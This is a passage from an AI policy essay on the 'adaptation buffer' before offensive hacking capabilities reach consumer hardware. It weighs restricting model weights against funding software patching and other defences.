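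A small model may also make more mistakes per step than the large model it matches on a benchmark, so it may need more attempts. Pateder's extra 6 to 12 months for real work is a rough allowance for such problems. Short tasks, such as answering a question about a laboratory procedure, need no allowance for slow hardware.

### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time that society has to prepare between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability. It can be written as:

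buffer = date of wide availability − date of first appearance

The length of the buffer depends on what counts as wide availability. For exploit-building, groups that could buy or rent a server had access four and a half months after Mythos Preview appeared. For people who have only a gaming card, the forecasts above give a buffer of 6 to 34 months. A ministry worried about organised crime should plan around the four-and-a-half-month figure, while one worried about large numbers of unskilled attackers has more time.

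More efficient inference shortens the later part of the buffer in two ways. Better small models shorten it gradually. If the halving time were 2.5 months instead of 3.5, a model of GLM-5.3's ability would fit on a 32 GB card in under 11 months instead of 15. Better compression or offloading can shorten it suddenly, because it works on models that people have already downloaded. In March 2023, LLaMA went from data-centre cards to laptops in about a week. A method that made agents reliable at 2-bit compression would do the same for every large open model at once, and defenders would get no warning from a new release.

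People can use a buffer to prepare only if they know it has started. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do on the day it restricted access, so software companies could begin looking for flaws. If a developer kept such a capability secret for three months while its competitors made similar progress, outsiders would lose most of a four-and-a-half-month buffer. Announcing early also has a drawback, because other developers learn that the capability is achievable.

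How defenders use the time matters as much as its length. Flaws they find during the "head start", as Fasano and colleagues call it, stay dangerous until users install the fixes. An organisation that takes six months to install updates will still be exposed when a head start of four and a half months ends.

### Restricting weights or strengthening defences

One argument for restricting weights is that the later stages build on the second. Once a capable model is open, anyone can compress it, fine-tune it or use its full output probabilities to train a smaller one. Keeping the weights closed prevents people from doing any of this, although they can still train on the model's written answers. A developer who withholds the weights can also publish them later.

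How long protecting weights delays the spread of a dangerous capability depends partly on how large a model must be to have it. In slides on the "meek models" argument of Gundlach and colleagues, Thompson writes that if only big models have advanced capabilities, protecting them from theft becomes crucial, because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. If small models are capable too, the technology spreads widely, including to developing countries and cybercriminals. More efficient small models therefore make guarding any single set of weights less useful.

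Restriction also works only while every capable developer takes part. Suppose five companies could release a model at this level, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%. An American rule would not have stopped Z.ai. An agreement between the United States and China could delay releases for longer, but it would have to last through each new generation of models and cover smaller developers as they caught up.

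Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai takes the opposite view, because it thinks open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools that a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. The company also added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though these do little once people run the weights themselves. The argument about access is stronger, because a volunteer who maintains important software may not be on any company's list of trusted partners.

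Investing in defence also helps even if the forecast is wrong. A patched browser resists an attacker using a closed model, a rented server or a gaming card, whether the attack comes in 2026 or 2029. Governments could pay maintainers to fix widely used software, help hospitals install updates quickly, and replace systems whose makers no longer support them. This work is slow, and some of it would take longer than the whole buffer.

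For hacking, most of the money therefore seems better spent on defence, with short restrictions on release to give software makers time to fix vulnerabilities first. A delay of even two months is useful if they know in advance what they need to fix. Restricting models with dangerous biological abilities, or filtering their training data, would be more useful than similar measures against hacking, because vaccines and laboratory controls can take years to put in place and human bodies can't be patched like software.
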